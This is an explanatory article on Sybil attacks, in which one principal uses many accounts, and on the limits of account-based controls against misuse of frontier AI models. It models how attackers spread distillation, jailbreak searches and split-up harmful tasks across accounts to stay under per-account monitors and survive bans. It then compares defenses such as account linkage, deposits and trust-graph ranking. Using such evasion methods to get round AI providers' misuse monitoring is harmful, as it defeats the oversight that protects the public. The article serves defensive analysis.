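# Sybil resistance and its limits as a control on access to dangerous AI capabilities

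## Per-account limits and Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one person or organisation uses many accounts or credentials in a system whose rules assume one each. The term comes from research on computer networks, but the problem affects any service that applies rules per account, such as shops that allow one discount per customer, polls that allow one vote per reader and, more recently, companies that sell access to AI models. Sybil resistance is the extent to which a system makes extra identities impossible to get, too expensive to be worthwhile, or useless.

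The companies with the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, control misuse largely through accounts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy against deliberate misuse, which includes monitoring and restrictions on access. It suggests restricting a user who often triggers the monitors. In practice, such a restriction falls on an account, and the principal, meaning the person or organisation that controls the account and benefits from its use, may have other accounts.

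### How people reach a model

Most people use AI models through a chat service, which they sign in to on a website or app, either free or by subscription. Software developers use a programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests and get answers back. They pay by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Many larger companies buy the same models through a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), where they already rent storage and computing power.

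On a cloud platform, the customer's account may not be with the model's maker. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares the two main ways AWS offers Claude models. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the service and sets the caps. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the service, sets the caps and polices misuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS can keep flagged requests, or for some Claude models all requests, for up to 30 days, and does not share them with the model's maker.

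A firm that signs up for Claude Platform on AWS also gets a new Anthropic organisation, separate from any it already has. An honest company can therefore hold three accounts for one family of models, two with Anthropic and one with AWS, and quite possibly nobody outside the company counts them together. So the number of accounts a principal holds is a poor sign of bad faith on its own.

### What hangs on the account

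The simplest control is a per-account cap, which limits how much one account can use a model in a given period. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a ChatGPT Plus subscription allows 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in a five-hour window, and a weekly limit may also apply. Eligible subscribers can buy an instant reset of both limits, and the Pro plans currently have no five-hour limit, so this cap seems to serve pricing at least as much as safety. Everyday text chat on a free account has no fixed cap, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, though safeguards against abuse still apply.

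Caps on the API are far higher. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that model, listed limits of 500 requests a minute on the lowest paid tier and 15,000 on the highest, with customers moving up as they spent more. OpenAI says it sets such limits to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and manage the load on its machines. Its example of abuse is a flood of requests meant to disrupt the service, which differs from the misuse that worries safety researchers. It applies the limits to an organisation and its projects, not to individual users.

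Anthropic also applies its limits per organisation. Its *Rate limits* gives monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the three standard tiers. New customers may start in an evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic lists among its protections against fraud and abuse. These low starting limits make a new account less useful to a Sybil attacker than an old one.

Alongside the caps, providers run misuse classifiers, programs that score requests for signs of a forbidden purpose. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for GPT-5, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Many of these organisations run apps with their own users, so OpenAI recommends that they attach a stable code identifying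 the end user to each request. OpenAI can then block one person and leave the rest of the app running. The developer then has to deal with Sybil attacks itself because, as OpenAI cautions, the blocks work only if the developer stops blocked users from opening new accounts.

The scores also accumulate into an account history. For GPT-5.6, if OpenAI's systems identify a high volume of an account's recent cybersecurity or biology requests as risky, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from that account, even those on harmless subjects. The checks stop once recent activity no longer meets the criteria. Activity in one OpenAI product can trigger checks in another if the customer uses the same account for both. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a similar approach for API customers, whose warnings depend on violations across their entire API account.

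Reviewing a user's history can catch misuse that checking single messages misses. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that split a forbidden task into small questions that each look harmless. On fifty hard multiple-choice questions about biology, GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weaker model split up the questions and pieced the replies together, the attack got about half of them right. Brown and colleagues find defenses that review all of a user's requests promising, but they assume the defender can link those requests through a stable account or identifier, which a Sybil attack takes away.

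Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms, or sign-up from a place it does not serve. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in its January 2026 report on the previous half-year. Neither figure is broken down by reason, so we cannot tell how many of these accounts were Sybil identities, the extra accounts of a principal who is supposed to have only one. Both figures are also counts of accounts, so banning one operator's ten thousand accounts would add as much to the total as banning ten thousand users with one account each.

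Regional blocks have faced a corporate version of the Sybil problem. Anthropic's terms exclude customers from certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries kept gaining access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Such a subsidiary is a genuine legal entity, but it gave a customer Anthropic had already excluded a second identity. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an excluded region, wherever the organisation operates.

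### Ten accounts instead of one

To see how extra accounts affect these controls, suppose a provider allows each account 40 requests a day, checks an account more closely after five flagged requests in a week, and bans it after ten in total. One person needs 2,000 requests for a task, and the classifier will flag 2% of them, or 40, spread evenly through the work.

A single account would need 50 days to finish the job. It gets more than five flags a week, so the closer checks begin in the first week. The provider closes the account at the tenth flag, around the 500th request, when a quarter of the work is done.

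With ten accounts, the same person sends 400 requests a day and finishes in five days. Each account collects four flags, one short of the number that triggers closer checks, and the provider sees ten fairly ordinary customers. If an investigator closes one of the accounts anyway at the end of the second day, the person continues with the other nine at 360 requests a day and finishes on the sixth day instead of the fifth.

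Ten accounts give a person ten times the volume allowed under the cap, though a customer who could pay for a higher tier gains little from this. In this example, splitting the activity also keeps each account's history below the detection threshold, so detection goes from certain to none. A ban on one account removes a tenth of the project's capacity instead of ending the project. All of this assumes that the provider counts strictly by account. If the provider notices that the ten accounts share a payment card, it can add their flags together, and most of the advantage disappears.

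Some jobs do need thousands of answers. One is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation is illicit when someone does it covertly and against the provider's terms. Because it requires so many outputs, that person has a strong reason to want many accounts, as in the 2026 campaigns against AI providers. Anthropic named distillation among its reasons for the ownership rule.

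### The origin of the term

Computer scientists faced this problem well before AI companies did. In a peer-to-peer network, computers share work directly with one another, and a common protection against a faulty or hostile machine is to give the same task, or a copy of the same file, to several machines. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur pointed out that this protection assumes the machines are separate, and that it fails if one operator is behind all of them.

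Douceur distinguished an entity, a real participant with its own resources, from an identity, the label under which others perceive it. For an AI provider, the entity is the principal and the identity is the account. In a Sybil attack, one entity forges multiple identities. Brian Zill suggested the name to Douceur, who cites Flora Rheta Schreiber's *Sybil* (1973), a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

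Douceur observed that most earlier research on electronic identity had dealt with persistence and unforgeability, not distinctness. Good passwords and a second factor let a provider recognise a returning user and keep impostors out of the account, but they do not show whether two accounts have the same owner.

An AI provider has an advantage over a peer-to-peer network because it issues every account itself. Douceur's main result is that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. But a provider also has a disadvantage. A network that relies on redundancy can often tolerate some false identities, as long as they remain a small share of the whole. A provider's millions of honest customers don't reduce the harm from misuse, which depends on how much one principal extracts.

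### Human, unique, identified, legitimate

"Verification" can mean establishing any of four facts about a user, and a check that settles one may leave the others open.

A check may establish that a user is human and not a program, but someone who solves ten sign-up puzzles by hand rightly passes that check each time and gets ten accounts. The provider has not established uniqueness, which means that each person holds only one credential, regardless of who that person is.

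A system can check that each person has only one account without learning anyone's name. For example, a club could scan each visitor's iris, compare the scan only with earlier ones, and give a numbered token to each newcomer. Each person would have one token, but the club would not know who holds token 312. To find out, it would need a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's legal identity, usually from an official document and a live face image.

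Verifying a user's identity does not establish their purpose. Providers treat the two questions separately. Anthropic's *Identity verification* has an entry for customers whose accounts Anthropic banned after they had verified themselves, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that verifying an identity does not grant access to the company's specialist cybersecurity models. To establish a legitimate purpose, a provider has to ask what the work is and who it is for. A security tester with a contract to probe a client's own network would pass such a check.

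These four do not form a hierarchy in which each includes the ones below it. A provider that inspects passports without comparing them with those already on file will open ten accounts for one passport, so it establishes its customers' identities but not their uniqueness. A parent company can likewise present half a dozen genuine registrations. A hospital's scheduling program has a legitimate purpose but is not human.

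What a provider needs to know about its customers depends on the control it wants to enforce. To limit each person's use, it only needs to know that each account belongs to a different person. To maintain a ban, it must also be able to recognize the banned person later, or they can return as a new user. To block a region, it needs to know part of the customer's identity, specifically its location and ownership. To decide who may use a model for offensive security work, it must judge the customer's purpose, which it can't do just by confirming that each account belongs to a different person.

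### Three tests for a defense

Defenses against Sybil attacks range from text-message codes to cryptography. They can be compared by the price of an extra identity, the burden on honest users, and their record of being evaded.

When evaluating a defense, it is usually more informative to ask how much money, time and risk of discovery a principal needs to get one more working account than to ask whether the defense can stop Sybil identities altogether, because a sufficiently determined principal can nearly always get one more. The answer should then be compared with what the principal would gain from the extra account.

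Identity checks also burden honest users, who must hand over personal data and wait for the checks to finish. Some lack the required document or phone and so cannot get an account. Providers sometimes ban honest users by mistake. Anthropic reported 398,000 appeals against bans and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026, or roughly one reversal for every ten appeals. In the previous half-year, it reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. These figures do not measure the rate of wrongful bans, since some wrongly banned users presumably never appeal. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work.

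Good evidence of what happens when people with something to gain try to get past a Sybil defense is scarce, because a provider sees only the Sybil identities it catches, and a rise in bans could equally reflect better detection or more attackers. Anthropic's regional block is one of the clearer cases, since the company itself reported that excluded firms were getting around it and then changed the rule. An experiment such as that of Brown and colleagues can measure an attack and a defense under controlled conditions, but its attackers have a fixed budget and no livelihood at stake.

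## What an extra account costs and what a limit is worth

The total cost of an attacker's project depends on the price of each extra account, how much use the provider allows per account, and how quickly the provider closes accounts, so an attacker can learn little from the price of one account alone.

### The bill for an account farm

An account farm is a pool of accounts that one operator creates or buys in bulk. Suppose an attacker needs Q exchanges with a model within T days, where an exchange is one request and its answer. The provider caps each account at q exchanges a day, and each account has the same chance h of being banned on any given day. A new account costs c.

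To finish on time, the attacker must send Q/T exchanges a day, so they need Q/(qT) accounts working at once. The provider closes a share h of these every day, and replacing them over T days takes another Qh/q accounts. Adding the two gives the total number of accounts bought, N:

N = (Q/q)(h + 1/T)

The bill is then cN.

A distillation project might need ten million exchanges in 90 days. If each account is capped at 100 exchanges a day and has a 5% chance of being banned each day, the attacker needs about 1,111 accounts at any one time and 6,111 in all, so most of the money goes on replacements. At $2 each, the accounts cost about $12,200 in total, or roughly a tenth of a cent per exchange. At $200 each, they cost $1.22 million, or 12 cents per exchange. These prices are illustrative, since real ones depend on the checks an account has to pass.

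An attacker saves little by slowing down. Taking 180 days halves the number of accounts needed at once, but the attacker still buys 5,556 in total, because an account runs the same risk of a ban on each day it is used. Halving the cap doubles the attacker's cost, as doubling the price of an account would, but it also restricts every honest customer who sends more than 50 requests a day.

The formula assumes that the attacker replaces a closed account the same day. This seems fair for large operations, since Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks that replace each banned account with a new one. The other values vary a lot in practice. With the numbers above, an account handles about 1,600 exchanges before the project ends or the provider closes it. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and the largest it has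 reported since averaged about 43,000, based on the totals cited in Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026).

The attacker must also pay for the model's answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists that price among the limits on an attacker, along with the difficulty of producing suitable prompts in bulk. If each exchange costs one cent in tokens, ten million exchanges cost $100,000, about eight times the bill for $2 accounts, and raising the account price to $4 would add little to the total. By contrast, in a cost model for manipulating crowdsourced fact-checking, *Gaming Consensus* (2026) finds that keeping accounts running costs orders of magnitude more than training the attack model or casting the votes.

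One account can do a smaller job of 500 exchanges in five days, and has a 77% chance of staying open that long (0.95 to the fifth power). If the provider closes it, the attacker buys another and continues. By the formula, the job takes 1.25 accounts on average, which cost $2.50 at the cheap price and $250 at the expensive one. Raising the price a hundredfold therefore adds over a million dollars to the cost of the large job and less than $250 to the cost of the small one.

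### When one ban leads to others

So far each ban has removed one of the attacker's accounts. But accounts with the same principal often share a payment card, a network address or a device, and a provider can use such data to infer that they belong together, which is called linkage. For example, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts that it attributed to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

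In the extreme case, a ban on any one account leads the provider to the entire farm. If 1,111 accounts each run a 5% daily risk of a ban, the provider will almost certainly catch at least one every day, so no account lasts much longer than a day. The large job then takes about 100,000 accounts instead of 6,111, which costs $200,000 at $2 per account or $20 million at $200 per account.

An attacker can guard against this by keeping the accounts separate, but that costs more. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines how much attackers save by sharing resources. In its phone verification example, an attacker verifies 60 accounts with 12 SIM cards. The 60 accounts cost the attacker $5.38 in total, compared with $8.74 for 60 people who each verify one account. So c is not really constant, and multiplying the price of a single account by the number needed overstates the attacker's total cost.

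Linkage can wipe out that saving. If the provider closes all five accounts on a phone number whenever it bans one of them, each account has a 23% chance of closure every day, and the large job takes about 23,700 accounts, nearly four times as many as before. The 38% saving on each account is far too small to offset that increase.

A provider could also limit how many accounts may use one phone number. In the same example, a limit of three eliminates the attacker's saving and adds nothing to an honest user's cost. Making every account more expensive is much less effective. The provider would have to raise the honest user's cost from 15 to 34 cents just to reduce the saving to about 17%.

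The provider can link accounts without identifying each one separately. Khilar hid simulated distillation campaigns in a public log of real chats and gave a detector 30% of a campaign's accounts. The detector recovered 96–100% of the total from similarities in the accounts' prompts. This is a best case, because the detector was given the campaign's size and Khilar set its thresholds on the same weeks used for the test.

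### Four kinds of misuse

How much an attacker needs extra accounts depends on the kind of misuse. The table gives one example of each of four kinds, assuming a cap of 100 exchanges a day and no linkage.

| Misuse | Example | Accounts bought | Bill at $2 each | Bill at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk extraction | Ten million exchanges in 90 days | 6,111 | $12,222 | $1.22 million |
| Repeated attempts against safeguards | 1,000 attempts, with a ban after every ten | 100 | $200 | $20,000 |
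| A task divided among accounts | Twelve requests, one per account | 12 | $24 | $2,400 |
| Expert help in a few conversations | 500 exchanges in five days | 1.25 on average | $2.50 | $250 |

Volume-limited misuse succeeds only with many exchanges, so a cap can slow it. Bulk extraction is the clearest case, and illicit distillation is its main example.

People typically make repeated attempts to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards would normally block. The daily cap matters less here than how many failed attempts the provider tolerates before a ban. If one attempt in a thousand works and the provider bans each account after ten failures, the search takes about 100 accounts on average. If one in a hundred works, it takes about ten. Stronger safeguards therefore make account controls more effective, because an attacker uses up more accounts getting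 past the safeguards.

Brown and colleagues, whose experiments on covert misuse are described earlier, found that jailbreaks worked much better on some models than on others. They allowed each attack method only twelve calls to the model per question. The most successful jailbreak method got about 67% of their biology questions right with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 19% with GPT-5, a later model. An attacker who finds a reliable jailbreak can also reuse it or share it, so only one person may need to do the searching.

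An attacker who divides a task can use extra accounts to keep each account's history short and harmless-looking. Brown and colleagues' method for splitting up questions was also limited to twelve calls, so an attacker who used a new account for every call would need at most twelve accounts and could finish in an afternoon without getting near a cap. Brown and colleagues point out that every new account takes effort and perhaps another payment method, and that switching between accounts may itself look unusual. But setting up twelve accounts takes fairly little effort, so a provider would probably have to recognise that the accounts belong together.

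Someone who needs expert help in only a few conversations doesn't need a Sybil attack, because one ordinary account is enough. Brown and colleagues cite a bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, in which one person died and seven were injured. The perpetrator had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A cap low enough to hinder questions like these would make the service useless to almost everyone else.

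### Weighing the bill against the prize

Whether an attacker pays these costs depends on what the result is worth to them. In *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, Margolin and Levine calculate a critical value for a given system and goal. A Sybil attack is worthwhile only if the value of the goal, divided by the price of an identity, is greater than that critical value. Douceur had shown that a system without a central authority can't prevent Sybil attacks, but Margolin and Levine find that the attacks may still be expensive in many applications.

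In the simple model above, an attack is profitable if its value divided by the price of an account is more than N, the number of accounts the attacker has to buy. Suppose the ten million exchanges are worth $1 million to an AI developer and require 6,111 accounts. At $2 per account the ratio is 500,000, far more than 6,111, so the attack is profitable. At $200 the ratio is 5,000, and the attacker loses money. The break-even price is about $164. If a criminal values a 500-exchange job at only $10,000, the break-even price is $8,000 per account, which hardly any honest customer would pay to sign up.

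Margolin and Levine suggest a recurring fee as a deterrent. An attacker pays a one-off fee again only after a ban, so that fee deters much less if the provider is bad at catching Sybil identities. A daily fee adds up even if the provider catches none. The large job uses 100,000 account-days, so a fee of a dollar a day would cost the attacker $100,000 whatever the ban rate. But it would also cost a legitimate customer $365 a year.

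### What honest newcomers pay

Any measure that makes new accounts less useful or more expensive also affects honest people opening their first account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that this is very hard to avoid wherever people can change their names freely.

They imagine a large community whose members meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get one point each and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets two points and the cooperator loses one. Members can look up the past behaviour of their partner's name but can't see who is behind it. In every round some members leave and newcomers replace them.

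If names are permanent, members can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. But when new names are free, a cheat can come back in the next round as a newcomer, and others will cooperate with them again. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single act of cheating, but then one malicious member or one honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

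Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Established members cheat newcomers some of the time, and the newcomers cooperate anyway because they want a good record. This discourages members from cheating and then changing names, because they would be treated as newcomers again. The overall loss is modest. If 10% of members leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95 points a round, compared with 1 if names are permanent. But Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does significantly better.

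The low starting limits that some AI providers set are a kind of dues. Suppose a new account may send only ten requests a day for its first 20 days, and 100 a day after that. In a long campaign with a 5% daily chance of a ban, an account would yield about 850 exchanges on average before its ban, instead of 2,000 without the starting limit. Honest newcomers face the same limit, but it doesn't affect those who send fewer than ten requests a day. Friedman and Resnick consider such slow starts less efficient than their own version, in which established members gain some of what newcomers lose.

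Dues deter only people who want to remain members. In the model, members give up a quick gain because a good reputation will be useful to them later. Someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question has no such reason to protect the account.

Entry fees let a community trust newcomers immediately, but they are hardest on the poor. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor players do, and a fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out. They conclude that the best available fee will often exclude some people and still fail to deter the richest.

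They prefer a system that makes it easy to get one identifier but hard to get more. An intermediary gives each person a single "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a particular community, and cryptography can prevent the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Anyone who wants a second has to use another person's real identity. Like the limit on accounts per phone number, this raises c for the attacker while placing almost no burden on honest users.

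### Attackers who can afford it

One objection is that the most dangerous attackers don't care about the price. A large AI company or a government could easily spend $1.2 million on accounts.

For small jobs the objection seems right. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation, apparently connected to the Russian state, that used Claude to build and run hacking tools and targeted more than 20 organisations. A $200 sign-up fee very probably would not have stopped it. Other attackers may not pay at all. The same report describes criminals with suspected links to the data-theft group ShinyHunters who stole companies' API keys, the codes that let a program use an account. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. For a thief like this, c is close to zero, and the victim is billed for any usage.

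Even a rich attacker may struggle to get enough accounts for a large job. Suppose they can get only 50 working accounts a day, whatever they pay. With a 5% daily ban chance, an account lasts 20 days on average, so the farm levels off at 1,000 accounts. At that size it can complete 100,000 exchanges a day, or ten million in 100 days. If linkage raises the daily ban chance to 50%, the farm levels off at about 100 accounts and the same job takes nearly three years. So when an attacker has plenty of money, a provider gains more from faster bans and a tighter supply of accounts than from a higher price.

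A three-year delay like that would matter a great deal to a company copying a competitor's model, because the model would be long out of date by the end. When Anthropic released a new model during a copying campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Hiding a campaign may also make it less productive, a loss the attacker can't easily fix by spending more. In Khilar's experiments, the campaigns that escaped every detector improved the attacker's model at most 42% as much as a campaign that made no effort to hide. They didn't have enough prompts that were useful for training and also looked like those of ordinary users. Khilar tested only one very small model, on school mathematics, so the figure could be quite different for a frontier model.

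Most attackers don't have a government's budget. Anthropic reports that individuals can now run hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Having to pay $20,000 for a hundred accounts could well deter someone working alone, unless they can steal access instead.

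## Peer-to-peer defenses: authorities, resource tests and trust graphs

The calculations so far have assumed a price for an extra account. That price depends on how well a system can tell a new participant from an existing one using a new name. Researchers studied the hardest form of this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where nobody controls who joins.

### Douceur's four lemmas

Douceur's argument that such networks can't prevent Sybil attacks uses a model that deliberately favors the defender. Entities send messages into a shared cloud, which delivers every message to everyone within a fixed time, and no entity can block another. They all have enough computing power to use ordinary cryptography but not enough to break it. An honest entity presents one identity, such as a code derived from a cryptographic key, while a faulty one presents as many as the others will accept. Real networks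 favor the defender less, so an attack that works in the model should also work in practice.

The model excludes direct cables between entities because somebody must install each cable, and a cable to a particular machine already shows that the machine is distinct. Without that kind of help or a trusted agency, an entity can only test newcomers itself or rely on what other participants tell it.

To prove that they are separate, two entities must do something that one entity couldn't do alone. For example, a tester could send each newcomer a random number and ask for two strings that, when combined with the number, produce a hash ending in a certain number of zero bits. The newcomer can find these strings only by trial and error. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the tester can check an answer with a single calculation. A tester could also ask newcomers to store a large block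 of random data, or to reply within a short time over a limited connection.

The first lemma is that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities, rounded down, because the test has to be easy enough for that participant to pass. If the weakest participant has an old phone and the attacker has a server a thousand times as powerful, the attacker can present a thousand identities.

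According to the second lemma, even a weak attacker can present any number of identities unless the tester tests everyone at the same moment, because a computer that has solved one puzzle is free to solve the next. At one puzzle a minute, it would collect 1,440 identities a day. Storage tests are a partial exception, since the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the data and expel anyone who has deleted it. But the test only works if the data fills most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for anything useful.

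The other two lemmas deal with vouching. The third lemma shows that if a participant accepts any newcomer vouched for by q identities it has already accepted, then q faulty entities can introduce an unlimited number of false identities. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough resources to get q identities through the direct test. When q is three, a single attacker with four times the resources of the weakest participant can do this.

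Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain many identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. Under the fourth lemma, the attacker can use the same computer to present a different identity to each group of q honest participants, and each group then vouches for the identity it tested. In a network of 3,000 honest participants where q is three, this gives the attacker 1,000 identities. A network that can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty can then tolerate only one faulty entity in 3,000.

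Resource tests can work without an authority only if all entities have nearly identical resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

### An authority with little information

A model provider is, at least formally, the kind of authority that Douceur's networks lack. But as Levine, Shields and Margolin point out in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur doesn't explain how an authority should establish that two applicants are different people. Of the 90 papers they reviewed that mention Sybil attacks, about half either recommended certification by an authority or offered no solution. They argue that in practice somebody has to check uniqueness manually or in person, which is costly and slow at scale. The authority must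 also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Most AI providers know little about a new customer and may have only an email address, a phone number or a payment card, each issued by another company for its own purposes. Douceur calls relying on identifiers issued by others implicit certification and warns that it is fragile. His example is CFS, a storage system that identified each machine partly by its internet address and so depended on the organisation that allocates addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the system's protection against fake identities, although the feature had nothing to do with storage. Similarly, a provider that allows one account per phone number depends on phone companies, which have no particular reason to limit each person to one number.

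Several of the lemmas therefore still apply to a provider. A sign-up puzzle is a resource test that people take at different times, so the second lemma applies to it. A provider that lets people sign in with an account from another company relies on that company to vouch for them, and so accepts any Sybil identities the company has missed. Being the authority solves the provider's coordination problem, because all applications arrive in one place, but the provider still lacks the information it needs to decide them.

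### Pricing identities without counting people

Resource tests can still be useful if the aim is to make Sybil identities expensive. The best-known use is proof of work in cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, where computers compete to solve puzzles and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the shared record. A participant's chance of winning depends on their total computing power and doesn't improve if they split that power among a thousand identities, so the system works without counting participants.

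Other cryptocurrencies use staked deposits instead. Participants lock up money, have influence in proportion to the amount, and can lose some of the money if they break the rules. Again, a thousand small deposits carry as much influence as one large deposit of the same total. Both methods resist Sybil attacks by making extra identities useless, but they give a rich participant more influence than a poor one.

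An AI provider gets a similar result by tying a customer's capacity to spending, as paid API tiers roughly do, but an attacker can still use extra accounts to keep each account's history short.

A provider could also ask for a deposit on each account and keep it if the account is banned. The bulk extraction job from the cost formula needs 1,111 accounts at a time and loses 5,000 to bans. A $50 deposit would tie up about $55,000 of the attacker's money at any moment and cost them $250,000 in forfeits. Customers in good standing would eventually get the $50 back, so a deposit would burden them less than a fee of the same size. But people who can't spare $50 would be shut out, and anyone the provider banned by mistake would lose the money as well as the account.

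Computing puzzles deter attackers less than deposits do. Levine and colleagues note that computing power is mostly a one-time cost, since an attacker who has bought the hardware can use it to renew identities indefinitely. They also note that even a high price per identity hardly helps in Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, because two identities are enough for an attack on a user's anonymity.

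### Using trust between people

Money and computers are easy to accumulate, but other people's trust may be harder to get. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) proposed a defense based on a trust graph, in which each point is an identity and each line, or edge, joins two people who trust each other. Edges represent strong ties, such as those between colleagues or relatives, and each pair has to share a secret key outside the system, for instance by phone.

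An attacker can freely create any number of Sybil identities and connect them to one another. To connect one to an honest person, the attacker has to deceive that person, and the resulting connection is called an attack edge. If there are many Sybil identities and few attack edges, the graph has an unusual structure, in which a large group of identities is connected to the rest by only a few edges.

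SybilGuard assumes that the honest part of the graph has no such bottlenecks, or more precisely, that it is fast mixing. If a walk starts at one person and moves at each step to a randomly chosen friend, its position eventually stops depending on where it began. In a fast-mixing graph of n people, the number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of n, so a network of a million people might need ten or twenty steps. A short walk from an honest person is then likely to reach any part of the honest region but unlikely to cross one of the few attack edges.

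SybilGuard uses a kind of walk called a random route. Each person makes a fixed random list that pairs every incoming edge with an outgoing one, so a route that arrives from Alice might always leave towards Bob. Two routes that cross the same edge in the same direction therefore merge and stay together. An honest person compares their own routes with a stranger's and accepts the stranger if enough of them cross.

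Two honest people's routes will very probably cross if they are long enough. A Sybil identity's route has to come through an attack edge before it can cross an honest person's route. All the routes that come through one attack edge merge into a single path and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each person along the path registers only one identity for each step count, so the number of Sybil identities that can get in through an attack edge is at most the length of a route.

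That length is about 2,000 steps in a network of a million, so one deceived person could let in about 2,000 Sybil identities. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced this number to about ten. It replaces each long route with thousands of short ones and compares only their final edges, which gives the attacker far fewer places to register. Some of an honest person's routes will still enter the Sybil region, so SybilLimit also limits how many strangers that person can accept through any one route.

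The table compares the two systems in a network of a million honest people. The last two rows assume that an attacker has tricked 50 of them into forming one trust relationship each.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Sybils accepted per attack edge | √n × log n | log n |
| Length of a route | 1,906 steps | 10 steps |
| Sybils accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
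| Attack edges needed for Sybils to outnumber honest people | about 500 | about 100,000 |
| Chance that a route crosses an attack edge | at most 9.5% | at most 0.05% |
| Total Sybils accepted | about 100,000 | about 500 |

The chance that a route crosses an attack edge is at most the number of attack edges times the route length, divided by the number of honest people. For SybilGuard, this is 50 × 1,906 / 1,000,000, or about 9.5%. SybilLimit uses about 10,000 routes per person, and on average at most five of them would cross an attack edge.

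Five hundred false identities would rarely change the result of a vote among a million people, but they are more than enough to misuse an AI model. If each attack edge admits ten Sybils, an attacker could get the 1,111 simultaneous accounts needed for the bulk extraction job by deceiving about 111 people. An attacker who wanted to divide a task among twelve accounts would need to deceive two.

Yu and colleagues prove that an attacker can always attach a small, fixed number of Sybil identities to each attack edge without noticeably changing how the graph mixes. Any defense that relies only on mixing has to let those identities in, however good its algorithm is.

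### Ranking accounts at Tuenti

SybilGuard and SybilLimit were designed for networks in which no participant can see the whole graph. A company that runs a social network can see its whole graph, so it can use a simpler method. SybilRank, introduced in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012), ranks accounts by how likely they are to be fake so that human reviewers can start with the most suspicious.

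The operator divides a fixed amount of trust among some accounts that staff have confirmed as genuine. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them. The operator stops after a small number of rounds, roughly the logarithm of the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that accounts don't rank higher merely for having more friends. Reviewers check the accounts that rank lowest.

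Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev are all friends. Three Sybil identities are also all friends, and one of them has befriended Dev. The operator gives Ann 100 points, and in each round everyone divides their points equally among their friends. After one round, Ben, Cara and Dev have 33.3 points each. In the second round, Dev passes a quarter of his points, 8.3, to his Sybil friend. After three rounds, the four honest people have between 6.2 and 7.4 points per friend, while the Sybil identities have between 1.4 and 1.9. If the rounds continued indefinitely, everyone would end up with five points per friend, so the ranking would be useless. This is why SybilRank stops early.

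Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with about 11 million accounts. Tuenti employed 14 people full time to review accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Reviewers checked the 2,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, all of which were fake, and then samples of 100 from each successive group of 50,000. About 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. The researchers estimated that reviewing those 200,000 accounts would take 570 hours, while finding as many fakes through user reports would take 10,300.

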